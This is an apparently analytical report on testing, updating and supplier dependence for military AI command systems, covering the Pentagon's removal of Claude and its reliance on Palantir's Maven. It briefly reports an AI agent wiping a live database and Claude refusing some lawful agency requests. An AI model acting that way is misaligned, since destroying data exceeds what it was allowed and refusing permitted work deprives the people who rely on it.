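### Keeping control after fielding

Permission to field the system should name an exact version, including the model's weights, the settings and any connected tools. Army servers can then block anything whose digital fingerprint is not on the approved list. If the vendor hosts the model, it has to run a separate, unchanging copy for the army.

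The vendor should announce each update in advance and list every component that has changed, the reason for each change and the results of the vendor's own tests. Testers cannot decide what to examine if the notice mentions only "performance improvements". The testers then run a standard retest set, which contains the same cases for every update. It should include past failures, fresh scenes, attempted break-ins and several complete tasks from first report to draft order. Half a day of testing with real users will catch problems such as a button that has moved.

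Testers should compare each update with the last version that passed a full test. If they compare it only with the previous version, small losses can add up unnoticed. A rule that lets each update be half a percentage point worse than the one before would allow a decline of 3.5 points over seven updates.

Some changes are too large for the standard retest set. For example, DOT&E has said that the Navy's missile may need another cyber assessment because its software has changed several times since the last one. An army should agree beforehand on what triggers further testing, so that nobody has to argue about it under pressure.

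| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording, colours or menus | Standard retest set, with extra time for users |
| Repair of a security flaw | Standard retest set, and a repeat of the original attack |
| Retrained or replaced model | Full test |
| New sensor, data source or tool for an AI agent | Full test of every function that uses it |
| Move to terrain, weather or a mission outside the operating envelope | Full test in the new conditions |
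| Unexplained change in performance | Immediate limits on use, then an investigation |

The last row depends on monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the system's performance. Suppose analysts normally reject 8% of the 500 boxes that the vision model draws each day. If the results are independent, chance alone will rarely push the daily rate above 12%, so a higher rate is worth investigating. But boxes from the same scene are not independent, so the army should set the threshold from several weeks of records.

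If analysts begin rejecting more of the model's answers, the cause may be the model, the enemy's new camouflage or a new team of analysts. Running the model again on an old set of images helps to identify which. If its answers have not changed, the model is probably the same and the world or the analysts have changed. A sudden fall in rejections also needs attention, because the analysts may have stopped checking the answers.

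When an update goes wrong, the army needs to return to the previous version, which engineers call rollback. This can be difficult because the new version may have saved maps in a format that the old one cannot read, or the old one may contain a security flaw that the update repaired. Units should practise rollback before they need it, and time it. The figure of 100 deaths in the example of the faulty update depends on the fault going unnoticed for some time. Good monitoring and a ten-minute rollback would reduce that number and justify shorter tests.

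Richard and colleagues call the decision to field an agentic system a "continuing act", because some evidence can only come from use. They recommend that evidence have an expiry date and an owner. Permission to use the system should therefore lapse unless someone renews it. Shutting down the software during a battle would be dangerous, so an expired system could continue to show its map but stop recommending targets. A senior commander could extend full use for 30 days by signing for it.

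### A year of updates every three weeks

The Army's air-defence command system, which links radars to missile launchers, offers a partial model. The Army plans to send DOT&E a new annex to the system's test strategy each year as the software gains sensors and weapons. A yearly annex is too slow for a system like NGC2, whose developers have worked in cycles of about three weeks.

An update every three weeks means about 17 a year. If a full test takes six weeks, one team would need 102 weeks to test them all. Two teams could take alternate updates, but each test would finish three weeks after the next version had come out. Troops who installed updates immediately would already have stopped using the tested version, while those who waited for the results would always have software that was six to nine weeks old.

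A more practical plan is to run two full tests a year and a one-week test for most other updates. It assumes that each update includes all earlier changes, so the army can skip an update without losing anything.

| Weeks | Test team's work | What troops use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Full test of update 1; skips update 2 | The last version approved in the previous year |
| 7–24 | One-week tests of updates 3 to 8 | Update 1, then each new version a week after release |
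| 25–30 | Full test of update 9; skips update 10 | Update 8 |
| 31–51 | One-week tests of updates 11 to 17 | Update 9, then each new version a week after release |

Each year, the team spends 12 weeks on full tests and 13 on short ones. It can use the remaining weeks to film new scenes, run trials with staff and deal with surprises. Permission lasting 30 weeks after each full test would just cover the gap until the next one.

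The plan works only if the vendor keeps the AI model unchanged between full tests, because a retrained model needs its own full test. The vendor could save its model changes for updates 1 and 9. If it released a new model every three weeks, one team could complete only eight full tests a year, and troops would get roughly every second update. Vendors may reasonably complain that saving up changes keeps a better model from soldiers for months. The army can then pay for a second test team or accept a narrower operating envelope for the new model.

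Urgent security repairs need a separate approval process. The vendor should apply each repair to the version that troops are using and change nothing else, so that testers can check it in a day.

Short tests will also raise false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless update, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the 13 will do so. Testers should respond to an alarm by running fresh cases held in reserve. If they get used to dismissing alarms, they will eventually dismiss one caused by a real fault. Any claim of a very low failure rate still depends on the last full test and on the argument that little has changed since.

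If 40 applications on one platform each had a separate update every three weeks, there would be 680 updates a year. The army should have the platform's lead company combine the updates into one numbered release. An application that misses the deadline should wait for the next release.

### What Agent Network's promise would require

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to give commanders options "within seconds". It is one of seven leading projects in the January strategy. The Pentagon's AI office is building it with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe and the companies Palantir and Lumbra. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises testing "throughout development and fielding" but names no test organisation, error limit or date for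 results.

To keep that promise, testers would first need separate claims for each command, because an agent that works with Pacific data may do badly with European sources. They would also have to examine the steps behind each option, retest the agents together whenever a new one joins the planned "interoperable network", and regularly compare the agents with a frozen copy.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Commanders' control is hard to test because if the agents find 30 possible actions and show only three, they have already made most of the choice. Testers could give experienced officers the same raw intelligence and count how often the agents leave out the option the officers consider best. They should also measure how long a commander needs to check an option that the agents produced in seconds.

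Outside opinion on such agents varies. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform. That limit holds for any fixed number of steps, but an agent can take more steps or hand the calculation to an ordinary program, so the argument does not show which military tasks will fail. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also described a company whose agent wiped a live database.

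Many defence offices are letting people build their own agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. An army could start with a register that gives every agent a named owner, a list of the systems it may use and an expiry date. If an owner moved to another post and nobody took over, the agent would stop working on its expiry date.

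## Planning for the loss of a supplier

An army that tests every update can still lose its software if the supplier withdraws, forbids certain uses or goes out of business, or if a government bars the supplier. NGC2's applications come from more than 60 vendors, and some of the smaller ones may run out of money or be bought by a company that drops their product.

Foreign buyers depend on the supplier's government as well as on the supplier. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from an American programme, and the imagery company Maxar disabled the accounts for several days. NATO and Poland face a similar risk with Maven, because the US government could restrict an American product even if Palantir wanted to keep selling it.

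### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to leave Project Maven. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which ran into 2019. The Pentagon therefore had months to pass the work to other companies. The project was also still young, and few users depended on it.

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The next month Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it continued its other work for the Israeli military. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. Replacing an AI service is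 harder than moving stored files, because the customer has to find out whether the new service gives equally good answers.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar contracts, but Anthropic was the only one of the four supplying a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A defence official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* said this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest share of the Pentagon's joint cloud service.

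Claude was also "deeply integrated" into Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which interviewed Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre. Maven included prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. These undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court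 for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected leaders should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier has no authority to add its own restrictions. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical tool. It denied wanting mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

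The Pentagon also has practical objections to limits set by suppliers. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack may not have time to call. Michael also feared that a model might stop working during a mission. If every supplier wrote its own limits, a commander using ten products would have to follow ten sets of rules, written by companies that would know little about the classified situation.

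Anthropic agrees that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its two limits, on weapons and surveillance, concern broad areas of use rather than particular operations. Anthropic argues for the weapons limit on the grounds that Claude is not reliable enough to attack targets without human supervision, and that its developers know how it fails. It argues for the surveillance limit on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use can still seriously harm Americans' privacy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so a customer that rejected the limits could leave.

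The dispute over weapons is partly about performance, which testers could measure. If Claude made too many errors, the Pentagon would have its own reason not to use it in an autonomous weapon. If it did well, Anthropic's argument would be weaker. No test can settle the dispute over surveillance, which is about whether existing law is good enough and who should decide until it changes. Tillipman's view that such questions belong to Congress and the courts applies especially to surveillance.

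The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could sabotage its own product. In a March memo, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court found that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use. It also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The company can change Claude only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

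A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took the Pentagon's worry more seriously. The majority noted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts' points are compatible. An installed copy is safe from sudden changes by the supplier, but an army that wants better models must accept new versions and so must keep testing them.

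### Two dates and two laws

Sources date the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to either 27 February or 3 March, because Hegseth announced it before he signed it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. The war with Iran began on 28 February, so the Pentagon was using Claude in the war while preparing to remove it.

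Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that there were two designations, made under separate laws. The first law, section 3252, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in Washington, D.C.

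The California judge suspended the section 3252 designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not shown that the company was likely to sabotage anything. She also pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after the designation and were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

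The Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority held that, under the 2018 law, a supplier's motives do not matter if the supplier might manipulate a product so that it fails to do something the department needs. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers subversion and deceit and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

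On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials supported the request and said the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force at the start of December.

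### Seven months to replace a model

On 5 or 6 March (the courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Some units moved at once. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton report that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

Other users resisted the change. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that some colleagues were delaying it or preparing to go back to Claude if the two sides settled. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large collections of data. An official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks manually in Excel.

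People who knew the systems gave very different estimates of how long a replacement would take. Defense One's sources said the military could need three months or longer, possibly a year or more, to get a tool as powerful back on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

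The change took about seven months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times (*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Early in October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, according to a Korean summary of the BBC's report (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

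Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and the contractors who praised Claude had an interest in keeping the workflows they had built. Neither he nor the contractors gave error rates. The Pentagon finished much sooner than Saunders had expected, but it has not published test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether certification was easier than he thought or whether the Pentagon did less of it.

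### Why a new model needs new tests

A replacement model needs a new authority to operate and new evidence that it can do the work required. Defense One's sources said operators would also have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models and re-examine how they share data with intelligence agencies that used Claude.

A replacement model needs to be tested in the workflows that will use it, as well as by itself. Suppose a workflow in Maven asks Claude to read 50 field reports and list every bridge, with its coordinates and condition. Another program then places the bridges on the map. Developers adjusted the instructions until Claude reliably produced a list the map program could read. A different model might write the coordinates in another format, in which case the program may reject them or put the bridge in the wrong place. The new model might also leave out bridges whose condition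 is uncertain, which Claude had included with a warning. It could score higher than Claude on a general test and still make this workflow worse.

Testers should therefore compare the two models on each whole workflow, as they would compare two versions of one model, and have experts judge the differences. They should include lawful military requests that a model might refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Staff also need new trials, as they do after a large update.

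An army should also keep the old prompts, settings and test results. Some officials wanted to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Without these records, they would have to repeat much of the work.

### Measuring dependence before a crisis

An army can find out in peacetime how much it relies on a supplier. The Pentagon had to do this for Claude in the middle of the dispute. In February it was reportedly asking commands how much they used Anthropic's tools, and it later ordered contractors to report their own reliance.

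The army should start by listing each function the software performs and the platform, model and cloud behind it. The list should also include what uses each function's output and how staff would do the job without it. To find anything missing from the list, the army can switch off one model during an exercise and see what stops working.

Next, the army estimates the time and money needed to move everything to another supplier and retest it. In an example with invented figures, a headquarters runs 60 workflows on one language model and has to replace the model but not the platform. Ten people do the work, at $1,500 per person per day. Security approval for the new model takes eight weeks, and other work can't begin until then because the workflows use classified data.

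| Type of workflow | Number | Person-days to adapt each | Person-days to retest each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and drafts | 30 | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| Database searches that feed the map | 20 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Target and strike planning | 10 | 10 | 30 | 400 |
| All | 60 | | | 690 |

Switching suppliers takes 690 person-days of work, so ten people need 69 working days, or about 14 weeks. With security approval, the switch takes 22 weeks, which would fit within a six-month phase-out, and costs about $1 million in labour. Retesting accounts for 460 of the person-days, so an estimate that covered only the engineering would miss two-thirds of the work.

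These estimates may be too optimistic, so the headquarters should rehearse the switch on a sample of workflows. Suppose it moves three summary workflows, two database searches and one planning workflow to another model, and the work takes 40% longer than estimated. If the remaining workflows overrun by as much, the full switch will take 27 weeks and miss a six-month deadline. Six workflows are a small sample, but rehearsing them gives better evidence than the developers' untested estimates.

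The rehearsal may also reveal functions that the headquarters cannot move. Two planning workflows, for example, might depend on a version of the model that the supplier retrained on army reports, without giving the army the retrained weights or training records. New prompts won't reproduce that version, so the headquarters must either pay to retrain another model or prepare to do those two jobs by hand. If it chooses manual work, it should assign staff and have them practise, because people who have relied on software for a year may have forgotten how to do the jobs without it.

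### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | The first supplier withdraws, restricts use or fails | A second licence and duplicated testing | Both products may need the same platform or cloud |
| Open interfaces, with published data formats | The army wants to replace one part of a system | Agreeing the formats and keeping them up to date | The new part still needs testing |
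| Open-weight model on the army's own computers | A company or foreign government cuts off a service | Computers, engineers and security repairs | The model may be less capable, and the army's own government can still bar it |
| Code in escrow, where a third party holds it for release if the vendor fails | The vendor goes bankrupt or drops the product | Fees and regular checks that the code works | The army needs engineers who can run it, and another company may own the AI model inside |

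Michael chose the first remedy. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any supplier's model might fall behind its competitors. But the army can switch quickly to a second supplier only if it keeps testing that supplier's product. Under the yearly plan, testing an update every three weeks took one team 25 weeks. A second product on the same schedule would take another 25, leaving the team two weeks a year for everything else, so the army would need another team.

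The headquarters could limit its spare model to the ten planning workflows. Retesting them takes 300 person-days, so two retests a year would cost about $900,000, almost as much as the labour for one complete switch. Armies do not lose a supplier every year, so this spare will probably never save money. But it would let the headquarters move its most important work within days instead of waiting five or six months, which may be worth the price in a war. In peacetime, one retest a year would halve the cost, although the test results would sometimes be many months old.

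Open interfaces are cheaper but save less work than their supporters might expect. If they halved the work of adapting the 60 workflows, they would save 115 person-days. Keeping a complete set of test cases, with answers experts have already graded, might halve the retesting and save 230 person-days. Even with the 40% overrun, the switch would then take about 21 weeks and meet the deadline. The army needs such test cases anyway to check updates from its existing supplier, so assembling them is probably the best first step.

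An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives testers the deepest access and a version that nobody outside can alter. An army could keep one for summaries and simple searches, where a less capable model may be good enough, and pay for a second commercial supplier only for planning. It should first check that the open-weight model's licence permits military use. Escrow suits a small vendor's application better than a large AI model. The agreement should list the events that release the code, because a contract that covers only bankruptcy won't help if a healthy vendor refuses to continue. Once a year, the army's engineers should try to build the program from the stored code to check that no component is missing.

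A second supplier also has to be willing to sell. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The former officials feared that the government could now punish any company that fell out of favour. OpenAI, Google and xAI supply models despite this risk, but a company still deciding whether to enter the market may weigh it differently. A military that accepted every supplier's restrictions, however, might be unable to use its spare model for the task to which the first supplier had objected.

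The Pentagon now has several models in place of one, but Maven's users still reach them through Palantir's platform. Replacing Palantir would be a much larger job than replacing Claude. The military would have to reconnect well over a hundred data sources, rebuild the workflows and retrain more than 100,000 users. Maven has also already replaced many of the older systems that the military might have gone back to. Palantir also shares in the common data baseline for NGC2. The Pentagon has not published an estimate of how long replacing Palantir would take.

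## Keeping enough expertise in-house to challenge a design

An army that cannot easily replace a platform needs its own people who can tell when the design is wrong. Suppose a headquarters notices that hour-old enemy positions look the same on the map as fresh ones. The vendor's engineer correctly answers that the map is working as designed. To get the design changed, an officer has to know how the platform stores the time of each report, show that another display would work better, and find someone with the authority to insist on the change. Checking the software against its specification won't help if the specification doesn't mention the age of reports.

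Critics of the Pentagon's reliance on Palantir fear that a military gradually loses the ability to challenge a design as it comes to depend on one supplier. This fear combines several claims that need separate evidence. In the table, "documented" means an audit, an official figure or a named official's statement supports the claim. "Reported" means the claim rests on unnamed sources, and "argued" means someone has given reasons but no actual case.

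| Step | How it weakens objections | Evidence at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's engineers stay while officers move on | Only the vendor remembers why the design is as it is | Turnover among officials is partly documented, partly reported; how long Palantir's engineers stay is not public |
| The vendor arranges the data in its own structure | Staff cannot rebuild the picture with other tools to check it | Argued, and Palantir disputes it |
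| Older systems close | Staff have no second answer to compare with the first | Documented by one official's statement, without a list of the systems |
| Specialists leave | Fewer people can tell when the vendor's explanation is wrong | Documented for the whole department, mostly reported for the AI office |
| Requirements come to describe what the vendor sells | Other designs lose before anyone tests them | Argued; officials have confirmed a funding order that names Palantir |

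There is no public case of Pentagon staff missing a flaw in Palantir's software because they had stopped understanding it. Chiulli's memo on the NGC2 prototype even suggests the opposite, since an Army official found serious flaws in a vendor's system within seven weeks.

### Who remembers the design

Suppose ten officers oversee a platform, each serves two years, and each needs a year to understand it. At any moment, about five of them understand it. If postings shrink to 18 months, the number falls to about three. A vendor's engineer who also needs a year to learn the platform but stays for six understands it for five of those years. Rotation brings in officers with recent experience of what troops need, but it leaves knowledge of the design's history with the company.

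The Pentagon's AI office has had four permanent chiefs since 2022. The third, Douglas Matty, started in April 2025 and was leaving by December, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Turnover seems to have been even faster in the post that oversees Maven. The Pentagon appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as Maven's programme director in summer 2026, but in November an unnamed source said that she no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who ran the programme, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The office's website now lists only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail."

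A senior post can be vacant for a few months without causing problems if experienced civilians remain below it, so the departures of technical staff matter more than the changes at the top.

### Data, and the systems Maven replaced

Customers of Palantir's software describe their world as objects, such as bridges and gun batteries, and the links between them. An army can own every record in the platform and still struggle to use them elsewhere if the links, the analysts' corrections and the access rules exist only in the platform's format. Toh and Mullins treat data as the military's newest dependency for similar reasons. Palantir told the Swiss magazine Republik (2025) that customers always keep full control of their data and the analyses built on it.

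An army could largely find out in a week whether it controls the data it owns. Its engineers would export one day's data for one division, load it into an ordinary database and try, without the vendor's help, to answer 20 questions such as which guns could have reached a certain bridge at noon. If they can't answer the questions, or if nobody in the army can explain why their answers differ from the platform's, the army does not control the data even though it owns it.

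The best evidence that staff are losing systems to compare Maven against is Stanley's statement that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, which appears to be an estimate. Closing old systems means fewer logins and less copying of data by hand, and some may have been so poor that agreement with them proved little. But when two systems disagree about where a unit is, somebody has to find out why, and staff with only one system lose that prompt to investigate.

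Users also change how they work. According to Harper, Stanley said they take the existing process and "reconstruct it" around the new algorithms. He meant this as praise, and the changes may improve the process, but after a few years few people will have worked any other way. Before an army shuts down an old system, it can save a month of the system's inputs and outputs and a description of how staff used it. Engineers can then replay those inputs through each later version of the new platform, which costs far less than keeping the old system running.

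### Palantir's growing place in the budget

The March 2026 order to make Maven a program of record gives it steadier funding and makes it harder to cancel. It may also help oversight by giving Congress a budget line to question. *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress for over $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to give more of its people access to Maven. The request exceeds the nearly $1.3 billion ceiling the Pentagon set in 2025 for a five-year contract, though Congress does not have to approve it.

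On 4 August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a memo entitled "Funding Palantir". It directed officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services by 31 March 2027 and to look for money to continue until the end of 2028. Feinberg did not specify the products. He said Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors to understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions, and that this had already led to improvements. The memo shows how far the department's relationship with Palantir has spread, but it is weak evidence about Maven because the money appears to be for managing factories and suppliers, not for command software.

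Wakeman (2026) points out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that the memo does not mention the justifications officials must give for buying without competition, though they may have written these elsewhere. A department official told Vincent that the order was "standard practice", that the department routinely issues similar memos for other companies and that the approach was "not exclusive to any single vendor". The official declined to name another company that had received such a memo through the same channel.

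That channel was Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a programme that began in February 2026 and places private-sector executives in the military's procurement system. Two unnamed sources said BOND had influenced the memo, and the official's own statement linked the programme to the memo. Executives may well spot delays that career officials have stopped noticing. But they could also skew requirements, because a person who has run a business on a certain kind of software tends to describe a problem in terms that such software can solve, and may do so without intending any favouritism.

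A requirement can also drift toward one vendor's product without any executive's involvement. Suppose an officer needs a tool for planning bridge crossings. The tool must reasonably exchange data with Maven, so the officer writes that it must use Maven's object format and appear in Maven's menu. Palantir can meet both conditions immediately, while a rival may need Palantir's help to meet either. No public document shows the Pentagon doing this with Maven. An auditor could look for it by comparing successive requirements with the product manuals of the time and counting how many companies could have met each requirement.

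Users have good reasons to like Maven, which accounts of dependence can easily omit. James Mazol, the senior research official, said at a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon was extending Maven to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau, and that "everybody wants this" once they see its power, as Harper reported. Combining dozens of sources on one map saves a headquarters hours of work. Soldiers might reasonably prefer Maven to a weaker product that was easier to challenge.

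### Who has left since 2025

The Defense Department's civilian workforce fell 10.7%, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures reported in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE's downsizing impacts at DOD*. The figures don't show how many of the lost staff could evaluate software. In one quarter of 2025, "technical" staff made up 43.6% of departures, but that category includes dental assistants as well as computer operators.

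The Pentagon never finished counting its AI experts, so nobody can calculate what share of them has left. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. GAO lists that recommendation as open.

The largest loss journalists have reported is in the AI office itself, which lost nearly 60% of its workers, including two top architects, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). An unnamed official spoke of cutting contracted staff by 80% and put turnover at "close to what, 60 percent?", so these are probably rough estimates. The department called claims of dysfunction "unfounded".

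Several of the people who left had worked directly on command software. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported that those gone by May 2025 included the deputy in charge of speeding up advanced command and control and the leader of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The office later abolished its chief technology officer's directorate. It told DefenseScoop that this would have "minimal mission impact" because each of its other directorates had strong technical staff. The change could be an improvement, since it puts engineers closer to the work, but it also removes an obvious place to appeal when a directorate's own engineers are under pressure to approve something.

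The Defense Digital Service, a 14-person team of technologists inside the Pentagon, lost its entire staff in spring 2025. WLS-AM (2025), citing Politico, reported that the director was leaving, along with 11 staff who took a resignation offer and two others. A Pentagon spokesman said the AI office would take over the team's work, although that office was losing people too.

Units that buy and run software have also suffered. Lea Kirkwood, who heads the Air Force's electronic systems programmes, said many of her 1,800 staff had taken on extra or different duties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost 'Substantial' Talent, Leaders Say*. The Intercept (2026) reported that a December 2025 memo at the Defense Information Systems Agency described cuts that left a secure communications unit unable to get software it needed. DOT&E's staff shrank over the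 same period.

The clearest official figures are for the AI office's Responsible AI Division. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, lists building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring among the division's tasks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled as of February 2026. The department then had 378 reported uses of AI, or 126 for each person in post. The armed services and agencies do most of the detailed work, so the three staff were not expected to check all 378, but they could hardly have advised on many.

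A department official told DefenseScoop that the department had "carefully managed the impacts of departures" and kept filling critical roles. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) recommends that the department assess what it has learned from its workforce reductions.

Most of these losses came from the government's own cuts rather than its reliance on Palantir. This complicates the critics' argument, because dependence may be as much a result of lost expertise as a cause of it. Some experts do leave for the vendor, however. Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, left in July 2026 to return to Palantir, according to *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026). He did not work for the Pentagon, and such moves can be proper, but they still take knowledge of how the government makes decisions to a company that sells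 to it.

The harm from losing specialists can be hard to see at first, because nobody complains about a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose each specialist has a 30% chance of noticing a certain design flaw, independently of the others. A team of ten would miss it about 3% of the time. After a 60% cut, the remaining four would miss it about 24% of the time, and a lone specialist would miss it 70% of the time.

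### What other countries chose

Ukraine has built its own command software, Delta, which shows reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map. Volunteers from the group Aerorozvidka started it, the defence ministry took over its development, and the government formally adopted Delta in February 2023. Engineers and users answer to the same ministry, so a unit that dislikes a design can ask for a change without reopening a contract.

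Delta's main outside trials took place at a NATO exercise that checks whether members' systems can exchange data, which is useful but reveals little about errors. Most accounts of its performance come from Ukrainian officials. State ownership did not protect it from attack. In December 2022, hackers sent its users messages carrying malicious software. Ukraine also uses Palantir's products. Delta shows that a state with skilled volunteers and a war on its territory can build command software quickly, but not that the software is more accurate than Maven or that a peacetime ministry could do the same.

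Journalists from Republik and the research collective WAV found that the Swiss army had considered working with Palantir five times and, after its own assessments, declined each time. In three of those cases, the deciding reason was lack of control over data, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions*. Republik had earlier described an internal army report that raised the fear that confidential data could reach the CIA and NSA. Palantir said the fear was unfounded.

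Palantir went to court to force Republik to print its replies. On 12 June 2026 the commercial court in Zurich rejected 22 of the company's 23 claims, according to Otero (2026) in *La victoria de un pequeño medio suizo sobre la todopoderosa Palantir*. Kurz (2026) reported in *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch* that the judges found Republik's factual account largely correct. Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026) said the company would not appeal. The ruling supports Republik's reporting but doesn't establish that data would have reached American agencies, a risk the army's experts could not exclude.

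The Swiss case matters here mainly because the army had experts who could examine a popular product and recommend against it before anyone depended on it, when refusing is much easier. By refusing, the army also gave up whatever the software would have added, and no public assessment estimates how much that was. The Swiss defence department has not ruled out working with Palantir in future.

In Germany, the best-documented objections concern rights rather than military performance. DW reports that the Constitutional Court, in a 2023 ruling on police law in the state of Hesse, essentially declared indiscriminate automated data evaluation unconstitutional. German intelligence offices have also passed over Palantir, according to DW, but neither decision shows whether the software would help an army plan a battle.

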